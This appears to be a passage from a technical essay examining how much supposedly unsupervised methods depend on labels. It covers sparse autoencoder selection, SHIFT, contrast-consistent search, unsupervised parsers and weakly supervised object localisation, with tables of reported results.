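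Some researchers tune SAEs without task labels. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which applies SAEs to images, compares five learning rates and five sparsity penalties by reconstruction error on validation data, a measure that requires no judgement about what the images show.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) also works with images. It chooses the weight of an extra sparsity penalty by monosemanticity score, a measure of how far each latent responds to one kind of thing, and keeps the highest-scoring weight that does not worsen reconstruction. ImageNet's test labels are not public, so the paper reports label-based scores on the same validation images it used to choose the weight. It argues that this is not selection leakage, because neither selection criterion uses labels.

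The choice of weight does not depend on labels, since scrambling the class names would leave it unchanged. But the claim that the label-based scores are "independent of the selection criterion" is too strong. If a weight happens to suit these images, both its monosemanticity and its agreement with the classes may be higher than they would be on new images. This bias is probably small, and computing the scores on new images would remove it.

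More seriously, reconstruction error can favour the wrong dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) compared two SAEs, each with an L0 of 5, on artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE given the correct directions had a squared error of 4.88, while the one that learned its own directions, which mixed several features together, had an error of only 2.73.

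A small example shows why mixing helps. Let recipes and units of measurement be two features at right angles, each with strength 1, and let the SAE use only one latent per text. Half of all recipes contain measurements. A latent that points exactly along the recipe direction leaves a squared error of 1 on those texts and 0 on the other recipes, or 0.5 on average. If the latent tilts towards measurements by an angle $\theta$, the average error becomes

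$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest, at 0.19, when $\theta$ is about 32 degrees. The tilted latent reconstructs recipes better but no longer represents recipes alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that whenever L0 is below the true number of active features, training moves away from the correct dictionary in this way.

They propose a different measure for setting L0, which also needs no labels. When latents mix the same features, their directions become more alike, so the measure is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

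$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|.$$

On the artificial activations, the metric was lowest when L0 was correct. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 it indicated also gave the best sparse-probing scores. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, which fits Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that a higher L0 gives better probes.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the evidence that the measure works on real models still comes from labelled probing tasks. But a researcher can now apply it to her own dictionaries without labels, relying on that evidence as she would on any published result. The measure only helps her choose L0, so she still has to choose a layer, a threshold and a strength.

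Better reconstruction has not reliably led to better task performance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from about 15 months of development and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they note that newer designs improved reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, and conclude that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

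### Does interpretability predict steering?

Interpretability is another possible criterion for choosing an SAE. If SAEs with easily described latents also steered well, a researcher could choose the most interpretable SAE and skip the steering tests. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this relationship on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six values of L0.

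They measured interpretability much as McDougall and colleagues tested their explanations, with 14 passages per latent. This uses a model's judgements but no task-specific labels. They measured steering with the AxBench procedure, using six strengths and the same split of ten instructions into halves. They averaged each SAE's scores over 100 latents.

They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, it is

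$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one will also steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Even this modest agreement may come partly from differences in L0. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 at an L0 of about 520. Interpretability is therefore a weak guide for choosing between designs once L0 is fixed.

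Reconstruction was a worse guide to steering. Its correlation with steering was about −0.2 on both of Wang and colleagues' measures, so choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would, on average, make steering slightly worse. Interpretability was also a poor way to choose individual latents. Steering with only the most interpretable 10% of latents lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B.

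### A label-free criterion tuned with labels

Wang and colleagues propose another way to choose latents for steering. They give the model the neutral phrase "From my experience," and measure how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence about the next token. Let $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ be the $k$ highest token probabilities. The measure is the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}$$

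when the latent is amplified. With $k = 1$, it depends only on the most likely token. If that token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $C_1$ falls by 1.39. They look for latents that cause large changes in either direction.

Computing this needs no labels, but the selection procedure built around it does. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed sets from the top one to five latents in each direction and from larger shares of the ranking. They tested the sets for steering and used the judge's grades to pick the best, and with it the direction and number of latents. They also chose $k = 1$ by comparing steering scores for four values. On Gemma-2-2B, $k = 1$ scored 0.328 and $k = 10$ scored 0.245, not far above the 0.233 from the output score of Arad and colleagues.

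With this procedure, average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Some of this increase would appear even if the ranking were random. If one latent in six scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.15, but the better of two latents drawn at random would average 0.275. Wang and colleagues searched over more than two sets and do not describe retesting the winning set.

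They report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, which is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over steering without selection. Compared directly, their method scores about 30% higher than the output score. They used the same set size for both methods, which makes the comparison fairer, but that size seems to be the one that worked best for their own criterion.

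After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the two diverge most among the latents that steer best. The drop may also be partly noise, because each SAE's new score can depend on as few as one latent instead of 100, and noisier scores weaken any correlation. Wang and colleagues could separate the two explanations by choosing the sets of latents on half of the concepts and measuring the correlation on the other half.

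## Does choosing features by reading them count as supervision?

The cooking researcher could choose latents by reading, without contrast sets or judges' grades. For each latent, Neuronpedia shows the passages on which it is most active, often with the words it makes more likely and a one-line description. After reading these, she keeps, drops or names the latent. A language model can do the same reading for her. Whoever does the reading judges each latent but doesn't label any texts.

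### Is a verdict on a latent a label?

Suppose a researcher reads 100 latents and marks each one "cooking" or "not cooking". She now has 100 labelled items, just as she would after marking 100 texts, and scrambling the labels would change which latents she keeps. In *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing faulty automatic interpretations, experts inspect some of the 16,384 latents in a Gemma-2-9B dictionary by hand, and the software extends their judgements to the rest. This is how a classifier learns from a small labelled set, except that the labelled items are latents.

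One argument against calling this supervision is that interpretation normally means reading what a method has found. Training has already fixed the dictionary, and the reader need not have any concept in mind, so she may find one she would never have written a contrast set for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods starting from labelled data are poorly suited to finding mechanisms nobody expected, because they need data that isolate the behaviour of interest.

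Whether reading latents counts as supervision depends on how the researcher uses what she reads. If she describes every latent in a sample, including the ones she can't make sense of, her descriptions don't affect any later measurement. If she discards some latents because of what she read and then reports the accuracy of the rest, her judgments helped produce that accuracy, so they are supervision even though no text has a label.

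### SHIFT

The best-known example of the second use is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method Marks and colleagues developed to remove a classifier's reliance on cues it should ignore. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that learned gender would do as well as one that learned profession. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

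They first trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They then estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to the classifier's success on the training biographies. For a biography $x$ with profession label $y$, the effect of latent $j$ is

$$m(x \mid z_j = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x),$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession and $z_j = 0$ means switching the latent off. Gradients gave them an approximation for all latents without switching off each one separately. Sixty-seven latents, from several parts of the model, had effects above their threshold.

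Next, for each of the 67 latents, they read passages from general text and the words whose probability changed most when they removed the latent. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of these was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept a latent that was active on "nurse" and "RN". They then set the 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

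| Classifier | Human input beyond the biased training set | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keyword classifier | 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | verdicts on 67 latents | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | verdicts on 67 latents | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed using labels | gender labels on balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
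| 55 neurons removed using labels | gender labels on balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Oracle | profession labels on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is the one of the four gender and profession combinations on which the classifier is least accurate. A gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender.

Removing the latents chosen by reading closed 86% of the gap in profession accuracy between the original classifier and the oracle, and retraining closed the rest. Choosing latents by reading them also worked as well as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst group. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons, the model's individual units, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even using gender labels to choose which neurons to remove brought profession accuracy to only 75.5%.

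This is good evidence that the latents were readable enough to act on. It comes from one pair of professions, one small model and one set of verdicts, so it doesn't show much about how another reader would have done. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove signals that nobody has identified in advance, but they built the biased dataset themselves and knew that gender was the signal to look for. A reader who did not know which signal to look for would be a harder test.

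### What SHIFT avoided and what it still needed

SHIFT did not use gender labels. It also did not use profession labels for male nurses or female professors, whose examples could have taught the classifier to distinguish profession from gender. Marks and colleagues used both kinds of label only for testing and for the comparison methods.

SHIFT still needed profession labels for the training biographies, first to train the classifier and then to find the 67 latents. It also needed someone who knew that the classifier should recognise professions, and that pronouns and first names are not part of a profession. The training labels could not supply this knowledge, and marking the gender of every training biography would not have helped, because the new column would have matched the profession column exactly. The verdicts on latents therefore added information that further labelling of those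 texts could not, which makes SHIFT useful and is also a good reason to count the verdicts as supervision.

The keyword classifier is an easier way to supply similar knowledge. Someone listed ten words about nursing, such as "clinic" and "triage", and ten about academia, such as "tenure" and "dissertation". The classifier used only the similarity between a biography's activations and those of the 20 words. It closed 69% of the gap to the oracle without using an SAE or having anyone read a latent.

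Labelling a text is usually cheap. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each text that GPT-4o mini generated on request, so the 144 training texts for one concept cost less than a cent. A reader judging a latent must read several passages and find what they share, but she may have far fewer latents to judge than texts to label.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whether it labels a text or judges a latent, so the 67 verdicts carried at most 67 bits, compared with 14 for picking one latent out of 16,384. A mistaken verdict can do more damage than a mislabelled text, because removing a latent changes the classifier's input for every text on which that latent is active, while a label on one text is a small part of the evidence for a direction.

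Judging a latent also takes more background knowledge than judging whether a text is about cooking, which almost anyone can do. When Marks and colleagues asked people to describe latents, the annotators often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. The *DECODE* researchers recruited three experts with one to three years of interpretability experience and still gave them a 30-minute tutorial.

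### From a human reader to a language model, and back to labels

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. They ranked latents by

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot P)\,(\bar{z}_j^{+} - \bar{z}_j^{-}),$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction, $P$ holds the classifier's weights, and the last factor is the difference between the latent's average values on the two classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then took over the reading. It saw five passages and five promoted words for each latent and graded its relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Because the model often gave 0 to latents that were related, the team treated any higher grade as a sign of a relation.

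Human labels had a part in this too. The team labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the instructions wherever the model disagreed. They measured the remaining agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is moderate. They do not mention checking on fresh examples, so both figures may be slightly too high.

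The same paper also tested a version with no reader, which trains a probe on gender labels and removes the latents that contribute most to the probe. Karvonen and colleagues adopted this version for SAEBench, published the next year, to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. The benchmark based on SHIFT therefore uses the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without, so a good score on it is not evidence that a reader could find an unknown cue.

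Automation also made it clearer that the experimenter chooses which concept is unwanted. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifier relied mainly on profession. To get a measurable effect, the 2024 team reversed the task and removed profession so that the classifier would recognise gender.

Chanin later advised against using the SAEBench version to rank SAEs. With ten latents removed, the score fell during training for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. With many latents removed, it was negatively correlated with true quality on artificial activations. These problems affect the benchmark but not the accuracies that Marks and colleagues reported.

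### Pruning a probe by description

Kantamneni and colleagues used reading to test whether irrelevant latents explained why their SAE probes did poorly when the test texts differed from the training texts. For three such tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest differences in means and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. It was told how the test texts would differ so that it could give lower ranks to latents likely to fail on them. They then trained probes on the top-ranked latent alone, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

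Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 on a task about recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. For the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the paper reports a 0.077 increase after pruning but concludes that the task needs all eight latents. That conclusion makes sense only if the AUROC fell by 0.077.

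These gains are small and come from two tasks. They also mix the effect of good reading with the effect of using fewer latents. Comparing the results with those of a probe on the single latent with the largest difference in means, which can be chosen without reading descriptions, would separate the two effects.

The "living room" task also shows a limit of choosing latents by reading their descriptions. o1's top-ranked latent was described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 on the original English texts and 0.64 on the French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description was accurate for the passages it was based on, and o1 had information about the translation, but the description didn't indicate that the latent was specific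 to English.

### How language models write and score descriptions

In SAEBench, GPT-4o mini describes a latent after reading passages that activate it, with the active tokens highlighted. Some are the passages with the highest activations, and the rest are drawn at random, with higher activations more likely to be picked. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Ten of these are random, two are among the most activating, and two come from the weighted draw. The score is the share of correct predictions.

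If the latent is inactive on all ten random passages, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Chanin measured an average of 0.839 for a standard Gemma SAE, which is less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score. The correct answers come from the latent's own activity, so scoring needs no human labels. But it tests only whether the description predicts that activity, which it can do without matching the concept a researcher has in mind. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline.

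Descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description read "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it. In another case, reading a latent exposed a flaw in the data. The latent was active mainly on full stops, yet it separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. The team could have found the same flaw without an SAE, since an ordinary probe run over general text also responded most strongly to punctuation.

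Wu and colleagues point out that SAEs and supervised dictionaries both rely on language models, but at different stages. An SAE is trained first, and then a language model reads examples and supplies a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge". With a supervised dictionary, the name comes first, then a language model writes texts about the bridge, and training fits a direction to them. Because a language model links the direction to the words in both cases, calling only one of them supervised overstates the difference. However, somebody must list the concepts before building a supervised dictionary, while an SAE can find concepts that nobody listed.

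### Showing only the best examples

Curation also affects what readers of a paper see. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable latents were on a scale from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6, while the 30 latents with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 81.5. Those 30 were ranked by effect, not picked for seeming interpretable, but a paper that showed only them would still make the dictionary look far more interpretable than it is. Picking latents by hand could exaggerate more. If the ratings of random latents had a standard deviation of 20, the best tenth would average about 88.

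A random sample prevents this only if it comes from the whole dictionary. *ScopeSAE* (2026) draws 100 latents at random from a pool of "interpretable features" that have already passed filters on their activity and number of contexts. The paper discloses this filtering, but the average describes only the latents that passed.

The choice of passages for each latent also matters. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) notes earlier criticism that the most activating examples can mislead. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests this by asking raters to spot the one passage that does not belong with the others. Accuracy was up to 20% higher when the activating passages came from the top tenth of a latent's values than when they came from the bottom tenth. For the most interpretable latents,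 accuracy stayed above 75% even at low values, so the top passages overstate the interpretability of only some latents.

Reading only the passages that activate a latent cannot show what it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote new texts to match a latent's examples, and some of them failed to activate it. Raters compared 62 of these failures with real examples without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They called 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The study included only latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, so even well-described latents can fail to activate on texts that seem to fit.

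Blind rating removes one source of bias, because raters do not know where an item came from or what result the researchers hope for. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a compressed type of SAE with an ordinary one. Two language-model judges rated 25 latents from each, and the latents were anonymised and matched for activity level. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.74. The result was partly unfavourable to the new design, because the judges could name a concept for 84% of latents in the most compressed version, compared with 100% in the ordinary SAE.

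Agreement between raters depends on what they are judging. For *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated interpretations of 40 latents without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, was 0.84 for how plausible an interpretation was, while kappa was 0.58 for which relation label to assign. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted which passages would activate each of 30 latents, and matched 97.3% of a language model's predictions. Raw agreement can be high simply because most passages are inactive and are easily predicted to be so. The correlation between the human and model scores was lower, at 0.74.

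None of these studies tests the most important decision in SHIFT, whether to remove a latent. The nearest evidence is the kappa of 0.44 between people and Claude on whether a latent relates to gender. Researchers could run SHIFT blind by mixing the 67 latents with random ones, hiding each latent's effect on the classifier, and telling several independent readers only that the classifier should recognise professions. The readers' verdicts would still be labels, because the readers would know what the classifier is for, but the spread in the resulting accuracies would show how much the outcome depends on who reads the latents.

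## What did other methods called unsupervised owe to labels?

Hidden supervision is older than sparse autoencoders. In at least four areas of machine learning, researchers have re-examined methods that were supposed to work without a certain kind of label and worked out how much the results depended on such labels. One method, from interpretability, searches activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The others find the phrases in a sentence, the position of an object in a photograph, and the separate factors that vary across a set of images. In each area, researchers also trained a model directly on labels, which shows what the labels could have achieved if used that way.

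### A search for truth without labels

A language model can give a false answer even when its activations contain information about the right one, for instance because it has learned to imitate common misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the right answer from the activations without true/false labels, using a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

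It starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". Each question becomes two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". One of the two is true, but nobody marks which. The texts also differ in their last word, and a probe could easily pick up on that instead. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then fitted a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

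$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is smaller for confident answers. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which gives 0.85 in this example, and predicts "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

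In these pairs, the true text is sometimes on the "Yes" side and sometimes on the "No" side, whereas in the cooking researcher's prompts about onions and fences, the side of the pair was the label. The pairs are built on the assumption that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Scrambling the true answers would not change the fitted probe.

But the loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". A probe that is confidently right about every question has the same loss as one that is confidently wrong about all of them. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy under both readings on each test set and reported the higher figure. They also outlined a way to choose the reading without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it in their evaluations.

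The sign is a single bit, but it decides whether accuracy is 71% or 29%. A few labelled questions outside the test set are enough to learn it. If a classifier is right 71% of the time, a majority vote over 15 such questions will give the correct sign about 96% of the time. Taking the sign from the test set inflates the score only slightly, since a classifier that guesses at random on 400 questions would average about 52%. But doing so could hide a worse failure when the team trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on another. A direction that tracked truth in film reviews and falsehood in news stories would score well on both, because the sign would be chosen separately for each.

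The team used labels in two smaller ways. They balanced the classes in each dataset, which a user with only unlabelled questions could not do. To test how few pairs CCS needs, they trained it on the prompt that gave the language model its highest accuracy, which they needed labels to identify.

The main results are averages over ten datasets and five language models. They exclude a sixth model, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

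| Method | What the labels determine | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | nothing | 62.8 |
| The same, adjusted so that half are "Yes" | nothing directly, but assumes balanced classes | 67.2 |
| CCS | the sign | 71.2 |
| Main direction of variation between the paired activations | the sign | 70.1 |
| Direction along which the pairs form two clusters | the sign | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression on up to 600 labelled questions per dataset | all the weights | 83.7 |

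CCS achieved 63% of the labelled probe's advantage over guessing, using only one bit of label information. The two clustering methods did almost as well without the consistency loss. The simpler one, which takes the first principal component of the differences within pairs, achieved 95% of CCS's advantage over guessing. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from the way the pairs are built.

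### Other features that fit the loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is. Take any such feature $h(q)$, for example whether the question contains the letter "k", and set

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

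The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A perfect loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth. The proof doesn't establish whether a linear probe can represent a given feature or whether training would find it, so the team also ran experiments.

They tested the methods on film reviews, to be classified as positive or negative, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. Principal components and k-means, a standard clustering method, now separated the prompts by the added word. CCS results varied with the random starting point, and in many of its 50 runs it identified the added word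 every time.

The next version was less artificial. Each prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's opinion assigned at random, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's views once, in general terms, without giving her answer for the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes still reproduced her answers about companies, although they did fairly well on other topics.

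Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and their results support this well for the methods they tested. The results also imply that the original study used labels for more than choosing the probe's sign. That choice takes only one bit, but checking that the probe had found truth at all took an entire labelled test set. A user without labels could not have told the Alice probe from the truth probe, because both have a low loss. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one is using labels to choose the feature. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no principled reason to prefer one prompt to another.

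### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

Newer work has confirmed part of this criticism and moved on to other methods. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) trained CCS probes on nine datasets, with 30 random starting points each, using activations from the middle of Meta's Llama 2. CCS did not reliably reach a good solution on all of them. The paper also points out that any yes-or-no variable should be consistent.

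*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) replaces the probe with the language model itself, in a method called internal coherence maximisation. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every example, and a separate step repairs logical contradictions between the labels. The procedure then divides the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on the labels of all parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. It uses no outside labels at any step, and after several rounds its own labels should be consistent and predictable from one another.

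Labels for what Alice thinks would also be consistent and predictable from one another, so this method could have the same problem as CCS. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns of this problem, noting that a dataset may contain features that people cannot detect and that are more salient to the model than truth. In the banana experiment, the researchers knew about the other feature because they had added it.

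Descriptions of these methods have become more careful. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the search for coherent labels unsupervised, but adds that "viewed as part of the full training pipeline, the overall method is semi-supervised". It analyses coherence as a way to generalise from a limited number of labels without overfitting them. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when language models make things up, includes a version of CCS and states that it takes the sign from training labels. This version still uses the bit of supervision but avoids the test leakage.

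### Parsers tuned on fifteen sentences

Constituency parsing divides a sentence into nested phrases. For example, it divides "the chef chopped the onions" into "the chef" and "chopped the onions", and the second phrase contains "the onions". Supervised parsers learn this from sentences that linguists have divided by hand. Unsupervised parsers learn from plain text, usually by predicting or reconstructing words, and derive the phrases from the structure of the trained network.

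By 2020, many unsupervised parsers had a hidden source of labels. Their developers trained them on plain text but used their scores on about 1,700 hand-parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to choose settings or decide when to stop training. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) measured how much this mattered. They tuned four parsers without labels, using criteria such as how well the parser predicted words, and again with 15, 55 or 1,700 labelled sentences. They also trained an existing supervised parser on the same labelled sentences, setting a few aside for tuning. The scores are F1, computed here from the phrases that the parser and the linguists both identified.

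| Parser | No labels | 15 sentences | 55 sentences | 1,700 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN, tuned | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DIORA, tuned | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Compound PCFG, tuned | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM, tuned | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Supervised parser, trained | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| The same, with augmentation and self-training | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

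Tuning on 15 labelled sentences raised ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points and the other three parsers' scores by between 0 and 2.2, which moved ON-LSTM from last place to first. A reader who saw only the tuned scores would conclude that ON-LSTM's design was the best way to learn grammar from plain text, but DIORA was the best of the four without labels.

Tuning gains very little from more labels. Going from 15 labeled sentences to 1,700 raised ON-LSTM's score by half a point, while the supervised parser's score rose by 39 points. This is to be expected, because tuning can only pick the best of the available settings, and more labels don't help once a few sentences have identified it. A parser in training can keep using new sentences to adjust its weights.

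With only 15 labelled sentences, the plain supervised parser lost to three of the four tuned ones, so tuning can be the better use of labels when there are very few, depending on how well training uses them. The last row of the table adds augmentation, which creates new training sentences by swapping phrases between the labelled ones, and self-training, in which the parser learns from its own output on unlabelled text. With both, the supervised parser won even at 15 sentences. Self-training also helps unsupervised parsers, so the fairest comparison uses it for all the parsers. When Shi and colleagues made that comparison on another part of the newspaper data, the supervised parser with both techniques scored 56.6 and ON-LSTM with self-training scored 52.1.

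Vocabulary size, which most researchers had not thought of as a setting, mattered a great deal. Compound PCFG gained nothing from tuning and scored far below its published result. The main difference was that its developers had kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with a placeholder, while Shi and colleagues kept about 35,000. Most of the rarer words are nouns or adjectives, so merging them may give the parser useful information about grammar.

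Shi and colleagues also caution that the low scores don't prove that unsupervised parsers produce poor phrases. A parser might find sensible phrases that clash with the linguists' conventions. In that case, the labels contribute partly by supplying knowledge of those conventions, and a fairer test might be to measure, for example, the parser's effect on machine translation.

### Finding objects without boxes

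In weakly supervised object localisation, a model is trained to locate objects using labels that specify what is in each picture, such as a duck, but not where it is. The purpose of the field is to avoid the need for boxes drawn around the objects, which are much more expensive to collect. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), trains an ordinary image classifier, computes how strongly each part of the picture supports the class, and draws a box around the parts whose score exceeds a threshold.

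*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argues that labels for whole images are not enough, in general, to locate an object within an image. Suppose 90% of the patches of pond water in a collection come from duck photographs, but only 60% of the patches of webbed feet do, because the collection also includes geese. A perfect estimate of how strongly each patch indicates "duck" then ranks the water above the feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so the model needs further information to exclude the water.

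In practice, this information came from bounding boxes. Between 2016 and 2019, new methods reported large improvements over CAM, for example from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They also had more settings to tune than CAM. Some researchers chose their settings by the score on the test images. In one paper, the threshold was chosen by eye, after "observing a few qualitative results".

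Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same labelled images, which were separate from the test images, and tried 30 random combinations of settings for each. They repeated this for three datasets and three network designs. CAM averaged 63.8, and the best of the five newer methods averaged 64.0. On the bird photographs, about two thirds of the random settings did worse than assuming that the object is in the middle of the picture. That assumption averaged 52.3 across the three datasets, which fits Lao's point about how photographers frame their subjects.

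They then used the tuning images to train a simple network that predicts which pixels belong to an object. The network averaged 75.7, but it had settings of its own and no labelled images were set aside for choosing them. The team's extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), corrects this flaw by tuning the network on a fifth of the labelled images before training it on all of them. It also uses stricter measures and scores each model in its final state instead of its best state during training, because scores fluctuate so much early on that the peak is mostly noise. The trained network still scored higher, by 72.3 to 64.5, and none of the newer methods now beat CAM on average.

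| Dataset | Classes | Labelled images per class at which training beats tuned CAM | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| OpenImages | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

The network learns to find objects in general, so it can combine the single images from all classes. On CUB it effectively had 200 pictures of birds. The OpenImages labels also give more detail than boxes, since they outline each object pixel by pixel. The result is strong evidence that tuning was a poor use of these labels, but not that one label is enough to learn to locate something.

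### What can replace the boxes?

A researcher who has no bounding boxes cannot use them for tuning either. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much localization accuracy drops without them. They also tested replacements, using automatically generated approximate boxes to choose the model and the threshold. The table gives the share of test images on which CAM's box overlapped sufficiently with the true one.

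| How the researchers chose CAM's settings and threshold | CUB (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, with an automatic threshold | 29.4 | 46.8 |
| True boxes | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Boxes from a network trained on other datasets with boxes | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| Boxes from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions | 68.0 | 63.9 |
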